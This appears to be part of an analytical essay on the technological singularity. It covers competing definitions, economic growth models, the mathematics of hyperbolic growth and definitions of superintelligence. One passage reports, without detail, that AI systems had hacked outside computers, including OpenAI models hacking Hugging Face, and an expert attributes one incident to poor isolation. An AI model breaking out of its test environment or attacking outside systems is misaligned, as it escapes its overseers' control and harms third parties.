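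Yudkowsky thought the core claims support one another but the bolder claims tend to conflict. The first point is easy to accept, since accelerating technology could produce the means to improve intelligence, better minds could then speed up technology further, and the resulting world would probably be very strange.

A date such as 2045 is compatible with an event horizon, because a trend can show when people will reach the point beyond which they can't predict, without showing what happens after it. Vinge used the trend in hardware this way. Kurzweil's curve conflicts with the event horizon because it continues past that point. He predicts that machines will match humans in 2029, then extrapolates for sixteen more years, during which minds more capable than his own would be making many of the decisions. If nobody can predict what such minds will do, that includes how much computing power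 they will buy in 2045.

The date fits no better with an intelligence explosion. If superhuman machines took over computer design, progress should run at the speed of their circuits, and a trend from the era of human engineers would predict dates that are too late. Kurzweil's data come from a century in which human engineers did the designing, so they can't show how fast the work would go without them. He could answer that his model already includes feedback, since better computers help people design the next ones, but that feedback still depends on human designers.

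The event horizon and the intelligence explosion are easier to reconcile than Yudkowsky suggests. He uses the example of Deep Blue, the chess computer, whose moves nobody can predict without playing at its level. But a spectator who can't predict any of its moves can still predict that it will beat a beginner. Someone who doesn't know how a superhuman mind would improve itself might still predict that it would. This would be impossible only if such a mind were absolutely unpredictable, a claim Vinge had already given up in 1998.

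### Nine meanings

Sandberg found nine meanings in the literature and noted that many writers combine several of them. He regarded Yudkowsky's three as the major groupings. The table below sorts all nine by the kind of change they involve.

| Kind of change | Meaning | What would happen | Associated with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Accelerating change | Technology grows exponentially or faster, and the economy and society change with it | Kurzweil, John Smart |
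| Speed | Self-improving technology | Better technology speeds up the development of the next | Gary Flake |
| Speed | Infinite progress | The rate of progress reaches infinity at a finite date | Few, if any |
| Minds | Intelligence explosion | Intelligent systems improve themselves in a strong feedback loop | Good, Yudkowsky |
| Minds | Emergence of superintelligence | Technology produces a mind more intelligent than a human | The Singularity Institute |
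| Foresight | Prediction horizon | Nobody can foresee what comes next | Vinge |
| Order | Phase transition | A new form of organisation succeeds the old one | Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, Valentin Turchin |
| Order | Complexity disaster | Growing interconnection brings rewards and instability, and ends in a crisis | Didier Sornette, Geoffrey West |
| Order | Inflexion point | Growth stops speeding up and begins to slow down | Modis, the Extropian FAQ |

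Sandberg lists Vinge only under foresight, but Vinge's definition is almost word for word the one Sandberg gives for the Singularity Institute. Sandberg acknowledges that Vinge's essay uses several meanings.

Some of the meanings are close to opposites. A slowdown in technological growth next year would count against accelerating change, but it would be expected under the inflexion-point definition. A study by D. J. LePoire, which Sandberg describes, put the midpoint of progress in physics at about 1925, so by that definition physics passed its singularity about a century ago. Yudkowsky dismissed the inflexion point as a mere definition, because nothing interesting follows from calling that moment the singularity.

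The meanings also require different evidence. Sandberg points out that historical growth data can help test the idea of a long acceleration but probably can't support or refute an intelligence explosion or a prediction horizon, because neither needs to have shown up in the past. A superhuman mind might not require acceleration either. In a simple model that Sandberg takes from Yudkowsky, machine intelligence rises at a constant rate from a very low level while human intelligence stays the same. Observers hardly notice the early improvements because they are bad at telling one level of subhuman ability from another. The machines then seem to shoot through the narrow human range, although their pace hasn't changed.

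### A change in the economy's growth rate

Hanson gave the word an economic meaning. In *Economics Of The Singularity*, he uses it for a sudden jump in how fast the economy grows, which by his count has already happened at least twice:

- among hunter-gatherers, the human population doubled about every 250,000 years;
- after the adoption of farming, the farming population doubled about every 900 years, some 250 times as fast;
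- after the Industrial Revolution, world output came to double about every 15 years, some 60 times as fast as before.

Within each era, growth was roughly steady. Each jump took much less time than the economy of the previous era had needed to double. Hanson writes that if another jump of the same size occurred, the world economy would soon double every week to every month. Dividing 15 years by 60 and by 250 gives slower doubling times of about three months and three weeks. Starting instead from 6.3 years, a doubling time Sandberg cites from Hanson's earlier research, gives results closer to Hanson's range. Either calculation implies growth far faster than any on record.

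Hanson is more tentative about the date. The economy doubled nine times in the hunting era and seven times in the farming era, and it had doubled ten times in the industrial era when he wrote. If each era lasts a similar number of doublings, the next jump is overdue. If the better comparison is an earlier era in which animal brains doubled in size 16 times, the jump should come by about 2075. With so few past transitions, neither count is strong evidence. Hanson calls it foolish to expect all the patterns to continue, but thinks it would be equally foolish to ignore them.

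Hanson proposes that the cause would be a machine that can replace human labour, which earns most of the income in rich countries. He thinks the best chance of building one within a century is to scan a human brain and run a copy of it on a computer. Factories could produce such workers much faster than parents and schools do, and the workers would become cheaper as computers did. Hanson stresses that machines about as capable as people would be enough. His singularity therefore doesn't require the greater-than-human intelligence that defines Vinge's, and a superhuman mind that left economic growth unchanged would not bring it about.

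Hanson's version is also easier to refute than most, since economists already measure output. If human-level machines did most mental work for years and the economy still doubled every 15 years, he would be wrong. William Nordhaus's *Information Technology and the Future of Economic Growth* (2015) tested a related idea, that rapid growth in computing will eventually make economic growth accelerate sharply. Whether this happens depends mainly on how easily information can replace conventional inputs to production. His tests suggested that the singularity was not near, though they could only reflect the economy up to 2015.

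### Claims that it has begun

By the mid-2020s, people who ran AI laboratories were using "the singularity" to describe their own time. In June 2025, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, opened his essay *The Gentle Singularity* by writing that "we are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started" (Altman, 2025). The essay draws on all three of Yudkowsky's schools. Yudkowsky attributes the image of the event horizon to Vinge. "Takeoff" suggests an intelligence explosion, and Altman calls the use of AI tools in AI research a "larval version of recursive self-improvement", though he concedes that it differs from a system rewriting its own code autonomously. Fortune (2025) took the event horizon to mean the point at which AI begins to improve itself.

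Most of the essay, though, is closer to Kurzweil. Altman writes that the singularity happens "bit by bit", that people merge with machines slowly, and that progress is "one smooth curve" which always looks vertical ahead and flat behind. He adds that people adapt, so wonders soon become routine. Altman also makes dated forecasts, which an event horizon in Vinge's sense would rule out. He expected systems that reach novel insights in 2026, robots that do real-world tasks perhaps in 2027, and abundant intelligence and energy in the 2030s.

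If the claim is that progress is accelerating, evidence could count against it. AI tools might fail to speed up AI research, or each advance might take so much more effort than the last that the pace stayed level. Other parts of the essay are harder to test. Altman says that the 2030s may not be wildly different in the most important ways, but are likely to be wildly different in other very important ways. Few outcomes would contradict that prediction. The essay's description of a curve that looks vertical ahead and flat behind doesn't distinguish 2025 from other years, because an exponential curve looks like that from every point on it.

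In May 2026 Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, ended the company's annual product event by saying that humanity was in the "foothills of the singularity". In Semafor's *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about ‘singularity’*, he defined the word as "the era that we're in". No observation could refute a claim based on that definition, because it would be true at any time. He was more specific in a public conversation, according to *Cómo piensa Demis Hassabis, el Premio Nobel de Google* in the Argentine newspaper La Gaceta. He expected full AGI within very few years, through gradual improvement rather than on a particular day, and thought that nobody could predict with certainty what would follow. This view combines Kurzweil's gradual approach with Vinge's unpredictable aftermath, which are compatible because Hassabis places the first before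 AGI and the second after it. If many years passed without AGI, his claim about the foothills would be wrong.

Elon Musk, whose company xAI develops the Grok models, went further that summer, declaring that the singularity had arrived. Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity* reports that he cited AI systems that had hacked outside computers and solved open mathematical problems. The article interprets the singularity as a threshold beyond which people can't predict how the technology will advance, and notes that Vinge expected the trigger to be a surprise.

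The hacks surprised people, but ordinary security failures do too. Jon Crowcroft, a professor of communications systems at Cambridge, told Live Science that one of the incidents showed only that engineers had not properly isolated the AI system they were testing. A better test of a prediction horizon would be to collect forecasts of AI progress and check them later. If forecasters did about as well after the supposed threshold as before it, the claim would be false.

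In a podcast released on 25 July 2026, Altman made a stronger claim than in his 2025 essay. "We're now, like, in the singularity," he said, days after OpenAI had disclosed that its models had hacked the AI company Hugging Face. He doesn't define the word in the remarks that ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) quotes. ABC News explains it as the point at which AI can improve itself. The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* defines it as the point at which humans can no longer keep up with that improvement. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, whom The Week quotes, complains that none of the executives has defined what he means. Hassabis has in fact given a definition, though it doesn't help much.

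If Altman meant an intelligence explosion, the best place to look for evidence is inside the AI laboratories. InternetUA's *Технологічна сингулярність вже поруч* (2026) summarises an Axios article reporting that people there still set the research goals, check the results and manage the infrastructure needed to train the leading models. This is evidence against AI already improving itself without humans, but not against such a process starting to form. Read this way, Altman's claim would fail if progress stalled whenever people stepped back, or if each round of AI-assisted improvement made the next one smaller.

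The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggests that people might not notice the crossing. The Week reports that he compared it to falling into a black hole, where a person crosses the event horizon and is cut off from the rest of the universe for good, but everything seems the same as before. If so, the ordinariness of life in 2026 is no evidence against Altman's claim, but Altman can't know that the claim is true either. Bostrom saw only the "first stirrings" of self-improvement in the AI of 2026. He also saw that it lacked the ability to keep learning from experience, which people can check for, and he compared working with these systems to working with a brilliant recruit for whom it is always the first day on the job.

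## Does accelerating progress imply a singularity in the mathematical sense?

Progress can accelerate for ever without reaching a mathematical singularity. For a quantity to become infinite on a finite date, its growth rate has to rise with its own size. This equation covers growth with and without that feedback:

dx/dt = a·x^(1+b)

Here x is the growing quantity, such as computing power or economic output, and dx/dt is the amount it gains per year. Dividing both sides by x shows that the percentage growth rate is a·x^b, so b determines how the rate changes as x increases.

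- If b is zero, the rate stays at a. This is exponential growth, and it never reaches infinity.
- If b is above zero, the rate rises as x grows. This is hyperbolic growth, and it reaches infinity at t = x₀^(−b)/(a·b), where x₀ is the starting value.
- If b is below zero, the rate falls as x grows. The quantity still increases, but each doubling takes longer than the last.

In the table below, a is 0.1 per year and x starts at 1, so all three versions initially grow at 10% per year.

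| Year | b = −0.5 | b = 0 | b = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 15 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 16 |
| 19 | 3.8 | 6.7 | 400 |
| 20 | 4 | 7.4 | infinite |

When b is 0.5, the first doubling takes about 5.9 years and each later one takes about 71% as long as the one before. The lengths of these infinitely many doublings add up to 20 years, just as 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on add up to 1. When b is zero, every doubling takes 6.9 years, so infinitely many would take forever.

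It can be very hard to tell from data which kind of growth is under way. If b is 0.01, x reaches infinity in year 1,000. By year 20, though, it has grown by a factor of 7.5, compared with 7.4 for exponential growth, and ordinary measurement error would hide that difference.

Kurzweil-style exponentials therefore contain no singular point, and even the rising growth rate he claims isn't enough to produce one. If the growth rate of a quantity x doubles every ten years, regardless of how large x is, then x grows faster than exponentially but remains finite on every date.

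### Infinity on 13 November 2026

The best-known attempt to fit a hyperbolic curve to history uses world population. In *Doomsday*, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) collected 24 population estimates, from the time of Christ to 1958. Biologists usually assume that crowding slows population growth, as it does with fruit flies in a milk bottle. Von Foerster and his colleagues argued that because humans can communicate, a larger population can cooperate more effectively against nature, so the growth rate might rise with the number of people.

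The curve fitted the data well, with a typical error of about 7%. With the best value of b, about 1.01, it reached infinity at 2026.87, or Friday 13 November 2026, give or take five and a half years. Von Foerster and colleagues calculated that Napoleon, with the population figures available to him, could have predicted the date to within 30 years, and Charlemagne to within 300. They used the result to argue for birth control. They wrote that technology had always kept up with population, so their great-great-grandchildren would not starve but would be "squeezed to death" unless people cut the average family to just over two children.

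Their formula gives a population of about 200 billion at the start of 2026. The real figure was a little over 8 billion.

The fit failed because it depended on a loop in which more people produced more technology, and more technology allowed more people to survive. Alexander (2019), in *1960*, traces the failure to the slowdown in population growth that began in the 1960s. Technology continued to improve, but people did not respond by having ever more children. They could not have kept up for long anyway, because the formula requires population to grow by 10% a year by 2017 and by 99% a year twelve months before its end date, which is far beyond what human biology allows. The curve therefore had to fail before that date, though the data did not show when.

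The failure was also slow to appear in the population totals. Willms notes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that in 1994, halfway between the paper's publication and its predicted doomsday, there were more people than the formula predicted. By then the formula required a growth rate of 3% a year, twice as high as in 1960, while the real rate had been falling for decades.

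Von Foerster and colleagues were confident partly because they had to extend two thousand years of data by only 4%. That is a small extrapolation in years, but the feedback in their model depends on population. On their curve, population doubles fewer than five times between the time of Christ and 1958, then infinitely many times in the next 69 years. They had evidence that the feedback had worked for about five doublings, but that is little reason to expect it to last for another ten.

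### When machines do the research

Alexander suggests that AI could restart the loop, because money can buy machine researchers even if it doesn't lead people to have more children. Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of the mathematics of learning, had already worked out a version of this idea. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, starts at the point when machines can do the work of computer scientists, and makes two assumptions:

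dc/dt = R·x

d(ln x)/dt = A·c

In these equations, c is the size of the computer science community, counting both people and machines; x is the computing power that a dollar buys; and R is the rate of spending on machine researchers. The community starts at size 1. It grows as fast as money can buy new members (the first equation), and computing gets cheaper at a rate proportional to the community's size (the second). Solomonoff set A so that a community of size 1 halves the cost of computing every four years, roughly the pace at the time.

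Combining the two equations gives

dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

Once c is large, the c² term dominates, and this is the growth equation with b equal to 1. The community therefore becomes infinite for any positive R. Solomonoff calculated that this takes about 4.6 years if a year's spending at the initial price buys machines equal to the whole human community. With a tenth of that spending it takes about 11 years, and with a hundredth about 21.5, less than five times as long as with the full amount.

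Solomonoff estimated that 10,000 machines with the power of a human brain would cost $100 billion in 1985 and $100 million forty years later. If somebody then spent $10 million a year on them, the 11-year case would apply. He didn't expect anything to become infinite, and pointed out that infinities in science usually mean the equations are no longer valid. But he thought the community would very likely grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years.

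The second equation is doubtful because it implies that a community of constant size could keep halving the cost of computing every four years forever. Past improvements had come from radically new technologies, such as the transistor, and Solomonoff admitted he had only faith that more would be discovered. The record since then is not encouraging. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad cites evidence that the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. Chips kept improving at the usual pace only because companies put in about eighteen times as much effort.

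Later models allow for this. In a simple one, a technology's growth rate is proportional to S^p/x^q, where S is research effort and x is the level of the technology. The exponent p measures how much extra effort speeds up progress, and q measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as the technology improves. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* has a similar formula, in which the rate of improvement is design effort divided by "recalcitrance", or resistance to further improvement.

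As long as humans do the research, S grows only as fast as companies can hire. If machines do all of it, and their effective number rises in proportion to x, then we can replace S with x. The growth rate becomes proportional to x^(p − q), so b = p − q.

The returns-to-research parameter, r, is the number of times the technology doubles for each doubling of research effort, if progress continues at a steady pace. With fully automated research, growth is hyperbolic if r is above 1, exponential if r is exactly 1, and slowing if r is below 1. Growth can therefore be explosive even if ideas get much harder to find, as long as the growing number of machine researchers more than makes up for the added difficulty.

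The semiconductor figures suggest that r is roughly 5, because an eighteenfold increase in effort, or just over four doublings, produced about 21 doublings in the number of transistors on a chip. So the evidence that ideas were getting harder to find also shows returns well above the threshold. But the extra effort included capital as well as labour, and machine researchers can't replace chip factories. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip also doesn't necessarily double the research it can do.

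For AI software, r could be above or below 1. The studies that Genewein and colleagues cite suggest that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given result by a factor of three to six each year, which is 1.6 to 2.6 doublings of efficiency. How fast research effort grew is less clear, because effort could mean staff, computing power for experiments, or both. If effort doubled every year, r is between 1.6 and 2.6. If it grew as fast as the computing power used in the largest training runs, about fourfold a year, r is between 0.8 and 1.3. These figures are only illustrative, but they show that the choice of how to measure effort can determine whether the predicted result is an explosion or a slowdown. They also come from years when people did most of the research, and r could fall as the easier ideas run out.

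### Nordhaus's tests

Economists have known for decades that some growth models lead to infinity. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, Nordhaus (2017) explains that they treated this as a curiosity because productivity growth had not been accelerating and the models left out diminishing returns to research. His own model, a revision of his 2015 work, relies on a different feedback. Its two inputs are labour and rapidly improving "information capital", such as computers and software. The outcome depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily producers can replace one input with the other.

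If the elasticity of substitution between information capital and labour is above one, producers shift towards information capital until it earns nearly all income. The economy then consists largely of information capital producing more information capital, and growth accelerates. If the elasticity is below one, labour remains a bottleneck, and output per person eventually stops growing however cheap computing becomes. If it is exactly one, growth settles at a constant rate.

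Nordhaus ran a simulation with an elasticity of 1.25 and information capital that improved by 10% a year. Growth exceeded the range of his chart after about 70 years. Workers' share of income shrank towards zero, but their wages were soon rising faster than ever because the whole economy was growing so fast. This economy still has no mathematical singularity. In the limiting case Nordhaus derives, the growth rate rises exponentially without limit, but output is finite on every date. He instead defines the economic singularity as growth of more than 20% a year.

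He then looked for signs of it in American data, most of which ended between 2012 and 2015.

| What an approaching singularity should produce | What Nordhaus found | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of substitution between labour and capital above one | Too close to one to tell | Ambiguous |
| Accelerating productivity growth | A peak in the 1950s and about 1% a year in 2000–2014 | Negative |
| A rising share of income for capital | Up by almost half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Positive |
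| Capital growing ever faster relative to output | A slowly falling ratio | Negative |
| A rising share of information capital in all capital | A rise, though not for computers in the latest period | Positive |
| Hidden productivity gains showing up outside the technology industries | No broad acceleration | Negative |

In the simulation, growth passes 20% a year when capital's share of income reaches about 80%. If that share keeps rising at its pace since 2000, it would reach that level around 2100. The other positive test implies a wait of more than a century.

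The tests are good evidence that no economic singularity was under way by the mid-2010s, but weaker evidence about the date of a future one. Nordhaus calls his projection of capital's share primitive, and it assumes a constant pace for a process that is supposed to accelerate. Automated research could also run for some time inside a few companies before it had much effect on national statistics. In the forum discussion *[Link post] Are we approaching the singularity?*, one commenter accepted that the results count against an early singularity and thought that economic evidence alone would probably put the chance of one by 2100 below 50%. The commenter still saw a meaningful chance of one soon.

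Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth* similarly concludes that economics provides no good reason to rule out explosive growth this century, despite past growth of about 3% a year. This is a much weaker claim than that explosive growth is likely.

### How long could the feedback last?

Thorstad grants that AI may improve rapidly for a while, but he rejects the assumption that this would continue through the many doublings needed to far surpass humans. He considers the assumption so implausible at the outset that its advocates need very strong evidence, and he gives four reasons to expect a slowdown.

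One objection is that ideas get harder to find. Thorstad argues that the difficulty lies in the problems themselves, so it affects machine researchers as much as human ones, and that even a small decline in research productivity becomes large over many rounds of self-improvement. But the number of researchers would also compound over those rounds. Whether that growth offsets the decline depends on r, and the semiconductor figures suggest that it can do so even when productivity falls eighteenfold.

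His second reason is that exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in performance in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs. Transistor counts rose 33 millionfold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent. This is a serious objection to any model in which intelligence rises in proportion to hardware, but a less serious one to Solomonoff's model, in which extra computing power adds more machine researchers without any of them having to be more intelligent than the last. Genewein and colleagues also point to faster recent gains on many AI benchmarks, though they leave open whether further growth in computing power will bring linear or exponential progress.

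Bottlenecks and physical limits make infinite growth impossible in practice, but they leave room for a great deal of growth before they take effect. If nine-tenths of a process can be sped up without limit and the rest can't be sped up at all, the whole process runs at most ten times as fast. Chip factories, power stations and mines, for example, all take time to build. Engineers also can't go on shrinking transistors for long, because the best ones are already only about ten times as wide as an atom.

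Genewein and colleagues accept much of this. They call sustained hyperbolic growth a strong assumption, and expect obstacles in any finite system to bend the curve into an S shape long before it reaches infinity. It is unknown where the curve would bend for automated AI research, which they think has only just begun. In a footnote, they concede that only hyperbolic growth leads to an actual singularity, but note that people now commonly use the word for the outcome of any rapid AI takeoff, including an exponential one.

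Growth that eventually levels off can still bring enormous change. If the hyperbolic example at the start of this section levelled off at 400 times its initial value, it would have no singularity but would still reach that level in 19 years. Exponential growth from the same starting rate would take 60 years.

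## How is superintelligence defined?

Whether rapid growth in capability would produce a superintelligence depends partly on how superintelligence is defined. The main definitions all require it to do well across a very wide range of tasks, but they differ greatly on which humans it must outperform and by how much.

Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) defines superintelligence by comparing a machine with the best human brains, and his 2014 book *Superintelligence* words the definition more loosely. Yudkowsky's *Superintelligent*, a wiki entry last updated in 2016, requires the machine to beat every human. *Universal Intelligence* (2007), by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, measures intelligence on a numerical scale without using humans as the standard. Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind compare the machine with whole organisations of experts. Outlook India quotes a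 one-line definition from Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta.

| Definition | Compared with | Tasks | Measure of success | Reliability, autonomy and cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 1998 | The best human brains | Practically every field | "Much smarter" | Not specified |
| Bostrom's 2014 book | Humans | Virtually all domains of interest | Greatly exceeds them | Not specified |
| Yudkowsky | All humans | All cognitive domains | Better by a significant margin, or the best possible | Not specified |
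| Legg-Hutter score | Nobody | Every environment a computer could simulate | Average reward, with no threshold | Not specified |
| Genewein and colleagues | Tens of thousands of coordinated experts | Virtually all human activities | Better results in perhaps a tenth of the time | Must be reliable |
| Zuckerberg | Humans | Every kind of intelligence | Surpasses them | Not specified |

The fifth choice, whether the system must be feasible, exist or be in use, has no column because none of the definitions requires the system to be in use. A machine that never left the laboratory could qualify, even if running it cost far more than employing the people it outperformed.

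### Bostrom's definitions and their rivals

In 1998, Bostrom defined a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" at nearly everything, including social skills, wisdom and scientific creativity. A machine that excels only at technical work would not qualify. The definition leaves open whether a superintelligence is conscious and what it is made of, which could be a digital computer, a network of computers or brain tissue grown in a laboratory.

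Bostrom excludes companies and the scientific community from his definition of superintelligence. They can do things that no individual can, but he argues that they are not intellects and that they do much worse than one person in many fields. For example, nobody can have a real-time conversation with the scientific community. Bostrom's requirement of superiority at practically everything also answers Damien Sullivan's suggestion, in the 1998 debate with Vinge, that companies may already be superhuman.

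Bostrom's 2014 book defines superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest. This wording no longer mentions the best human brains, so "humans" could be read as typical people. Another of his wordings, quoted in a lecture by the computer scientist Yorick Wilks (2019), restores the comparison with "the best current human minds" but covers only "many very general cognitive domains". A machine that was brilliant at science, strategy and programming but hopeless at comforting people might meet the second definition but not the first. Bostrom concedes that the second is vague, and none of his wordings puts a number on "much" or "greatly".

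The book also describes three forms that a superintelligence could take. *Superintelligence 5*, a guide for an online reading group, summarises them:

- A speed superintelligence can do what a human mind can do, but much faster. The outside world would seem very slow to it, a problem it might partly avoid by being tiny or living in a virtual world.
- A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds. It is best at tasks that divide into parts, and it improves if it gains members or organises them better.
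- A quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that humans can't do in practice, much as humans can do things that other animals can't. It need not be any faster than a person.

Speed superintelligence corresponds to Vinge's weak superhumanity, and quality superintelligence to his strong superhumanity. The speed form may not fit Bostrom's general definition. A faster version of an ordinary person's mind would exceed the best human brains in every field only if speed could make up for a lack of ability, and Vinge's example of the dog suggests that it can't.

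Bostrom can exclude companies but still allow a collective form of superintelligence because he compares the collective form with existing cognitive systems rather than a single brain. According to EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence*, its overall performance across many very general domains must vastly exceed that of "any current cognitive system". These systems include existing companies and research fields, so a company that merely outperformed any individual would not qualify.

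Bostrom argues that each form of superintelligence could eventually produce the other two, so all three could accomplish the same things in the end, even though they would differ in what they could do directly. Max More's objection to Vinge applies here too, since human scientists haven't yet designed a better mind than their own.

It is also unclear how much a group gains from extra members. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of looking up a fact online. Someone who thought ten times faster would find it in a tenth of the time, but ten people searching in parallel would finish only a little sooner than one. In the discussion below the guide, a commenter claimed, based only on a personal count, that significant advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000, and blamed the way science is organised. Others replied that earlier scientists had already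 made the easiest discoveries. A well-run collective of machines could do far better than human science if organisation is the problem, but it would face the same difficulty if the easy discoveries have already been made.

Yudkowsky's definition is more precise about the margin. He grades a machine's performance within a domain on five levels:

- subhuman, or worse than most humans;
- par-human, or about as good as most humans;
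- weakly superhuman, or better than all humans most of the time and most humans all of the time;
- strongly superhuman, or better than all humans by a significant margin;
- optimal, or impossible to improve on.

Under Yudkowsky's definition, a superintelligence must reach one of the top two levels in every cognitive domain. He includes the optimal level because of games like noughts and crosses, in which a careful human can always force a draw. No machine could beat such a player, so a definition that required winning would rule out every possible superintelligence.

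In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares similarly define superintelligence as a mind much more capable than any human at almost every kind of prediction and steering. They use "steering" to mean choosing actions that bring about a particular outcome. Their "almost every" is a weaker requirement than the wiki entry's "all".

People can test Yudkowsky's grades in any single domain with clear results by having a machine compete against the best humans and counting the wins. Nobody could test every domain, but one in which the best humans did about as well as the machine would refute a claim of superintelligence by the 2016 standard.

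None of these definitions requires a machine to improve itself, although Good expected his ultraintelligent machine to design better ones. In *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by Artificial Intelligence?*, El Louadi and Ben Romdhane (2025) explicitly include a machine's ability to improve its own architecture in their definition of ultraintelligence, but not in their definition of superintelligence. They complain that other writers often use "ultraintelligence", "superintelligence" and "AGI" interchangeably.

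### The Legg-Hutter score

Legg and Hutter wanted a definition of intelligence that would apply to any system, however unlike a human. They surveyed about 70 informal definitions by psychologists and AI researchers and condensed them into one, an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments.

In their framework, an agent takes actions, and an environment responds to each one with an observation and a reward. In one example, the environment tosses two coins and the agent guesses how many will land heads, earning a dollar if it is right. If the coins are fair, the best strategy is to always guess one head, which is right half the time. If they are biased, an intelligent agent will eventually notice and change its guess.

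The score combines the agent's performance in every possible environment:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- Υ (the Greek letter upsilon) is the score, and π is the agent.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate, including random ones such as the coin game. Their rewards must never add up to more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ, so it lies between 0 and 1.
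- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a short program can print it, while a long random string has high complexity.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight that the environment receives. Each extra bit of complexity halves it, so an environment that takes 20 bits to describe counts for 1,024 times less than one that takes 10.

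The weights give higher scores to agents that prefer simple explanations. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits the first four numbers and gives 58 for the fifth, but 58 counts as a wrong answer on an intelligence test. An agent that preferred simple rules would have no advantage in a world where complicated rules were just as likely.

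The chess computer Deep Blue would score very low because it earns a high reward in one fairly complex environment and almost nothing in the rest. A crude learner that usually repeats whichever action has worked best after each observation would score higher, because nearly every environment has some pattern it can exploit. The highest possible score belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable explanation of what it has observed, gives simpler ones more weight, and picks the action with the highest expected reward.

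Genewein and colleagues use the score because it places every agent on a continuous scale, from one that acts at random up to AIXI, and doesn't require choosing which humans to compare agents with. If intelligence extends far beyond people on this scale, they don't need exact thresholds for AGI and superintelligence, as long as the two are far apart.

But nobody knows where humans belong on the scale. Legg and Hutter suspect that people would do well in extremely simple environments, but note that much of the brain is specialised for information from the human senses. They wonder whether people would score much higher than some learning programs. So nobody can yet use the score to measure how far a machine is above the human level.

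The score also can't be calculated. Finding K(μ) requires finding the shortest program that describes an environment. This means ruling out every shorter program, including those that run for a very long time without giving an answer, and no general method can determine which of these will eventually finish. The score also sums over infinitely many environments. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) describes the definition as unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly and proposes an approximation.

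Legg and Hutter never intended the formula as a practical test. They compare it with the mathematical definition of randomness, which requires a sequence to have no pattern at all, even though nobody can check for every pattern. If mathematicians instead defined randomness as passing a fixed set of tests, someone could construct a regular sequence that passed them all. Similarly, a definition of intelligence based on a fixed set of tests would invite people to build machines that passed those tests and could do little else.

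This is a good reason to keep definitions and tests separate, but the definition also has problems. The length of a program depends on the language it is written in, so K depends on the choice of "reference machine", the idealised computer that runs the programs. Legg and Hutter considered this a minor issue because switching machines changes the complexity of any environment by at most a constant. However, complexity is an exponent in the score, so a constant of 100 bits can change an environment's weight by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰.

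In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) showed how much the score depends on the choice of reference machine. They took an arbitrary rule of behaviour and imagined an environment that gives an agent no further reward once it breaks the rule. They then chose a reference machine that gives this environment an enormous weight. An AIXI built on that machine follows the rule to avoid losing all future reward, unless it already expects very little reward from following it. By choosing suitable machines, Leike and Hutter could push AIXI's score arbitrarily close to the minimum and that of any computable strategy arbitrarily close to the maximum, even a strategy that always takes the same action. These machines are contrived, but nobody has found a natural one that everyone accepts, and Leike and Hutter conclude that the score is "entirely subjective" without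 one.

*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) raises another objection. An agent's score depends almost entirely on environments that can be described in 100 bits or fewer, but almost all environments take more. Programs that short can hardly describe anything like a hospital or a parliament. Genewein and colleagues mention one remedy, which is to count only tasks of current and future human interest. That would make the score more relevant, but somebody would have to decide which tasks interest humans, and the formula was supposed to avoid that kind of choice.

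### Beating a whole research field

Legg and Hutter both worked on *From AGI to ASI*, which Genewein and colleagues published in June 2026. The paper treats the Legg-Hutter score as background theory and defines superintelligence by comparison with human experts. A superintelligence must at least reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, using the technology and knowledge of 2010. It must also be faster, perhaps by a factor of ten or more. If it were ten times faster, it would need one year to outperform 20,000 experts working for ten years, or 200,000 years of expert work.

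A group of that size is comparable to an entire specialised research field or a large corporation. Because groups are bad at some tasks, Genewein and colleagues compare the machine with the best result people could achieve, whether from one brilliant individual or a group of the ideal size. In conversation, for example, a machine has to outperform the best human conversationalist, not just the scientific community conversing as a group.

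Genewein and colleagues limit the human group to the technology of 2010 because, with no limit on tools, humans could in principle match a superintelligence at any task by building one and having it do the work. No machine could then count as superhuman. They believe that a group with ten years and 2010 technology could not build a superintelligence.

Genewein and colleagues also considered a "human obsolescence" definition, which would not need to specify a date. Under this definition, a system would be superintelligent if it performed virtually as well alone as with the help of a large group of humans. A chess program, for example, would qualify once a grandmaster's advice no longer improved its play. They rejected the definition partly because it might set a much higher threshold, since people using AI could keep making useful contributions long after machines had surpassed unaided humans.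 They also found the name misleading, because even if people could add nothing to a machine's thinking, somebody would still have to use it to produce things that humans find worthwhile.

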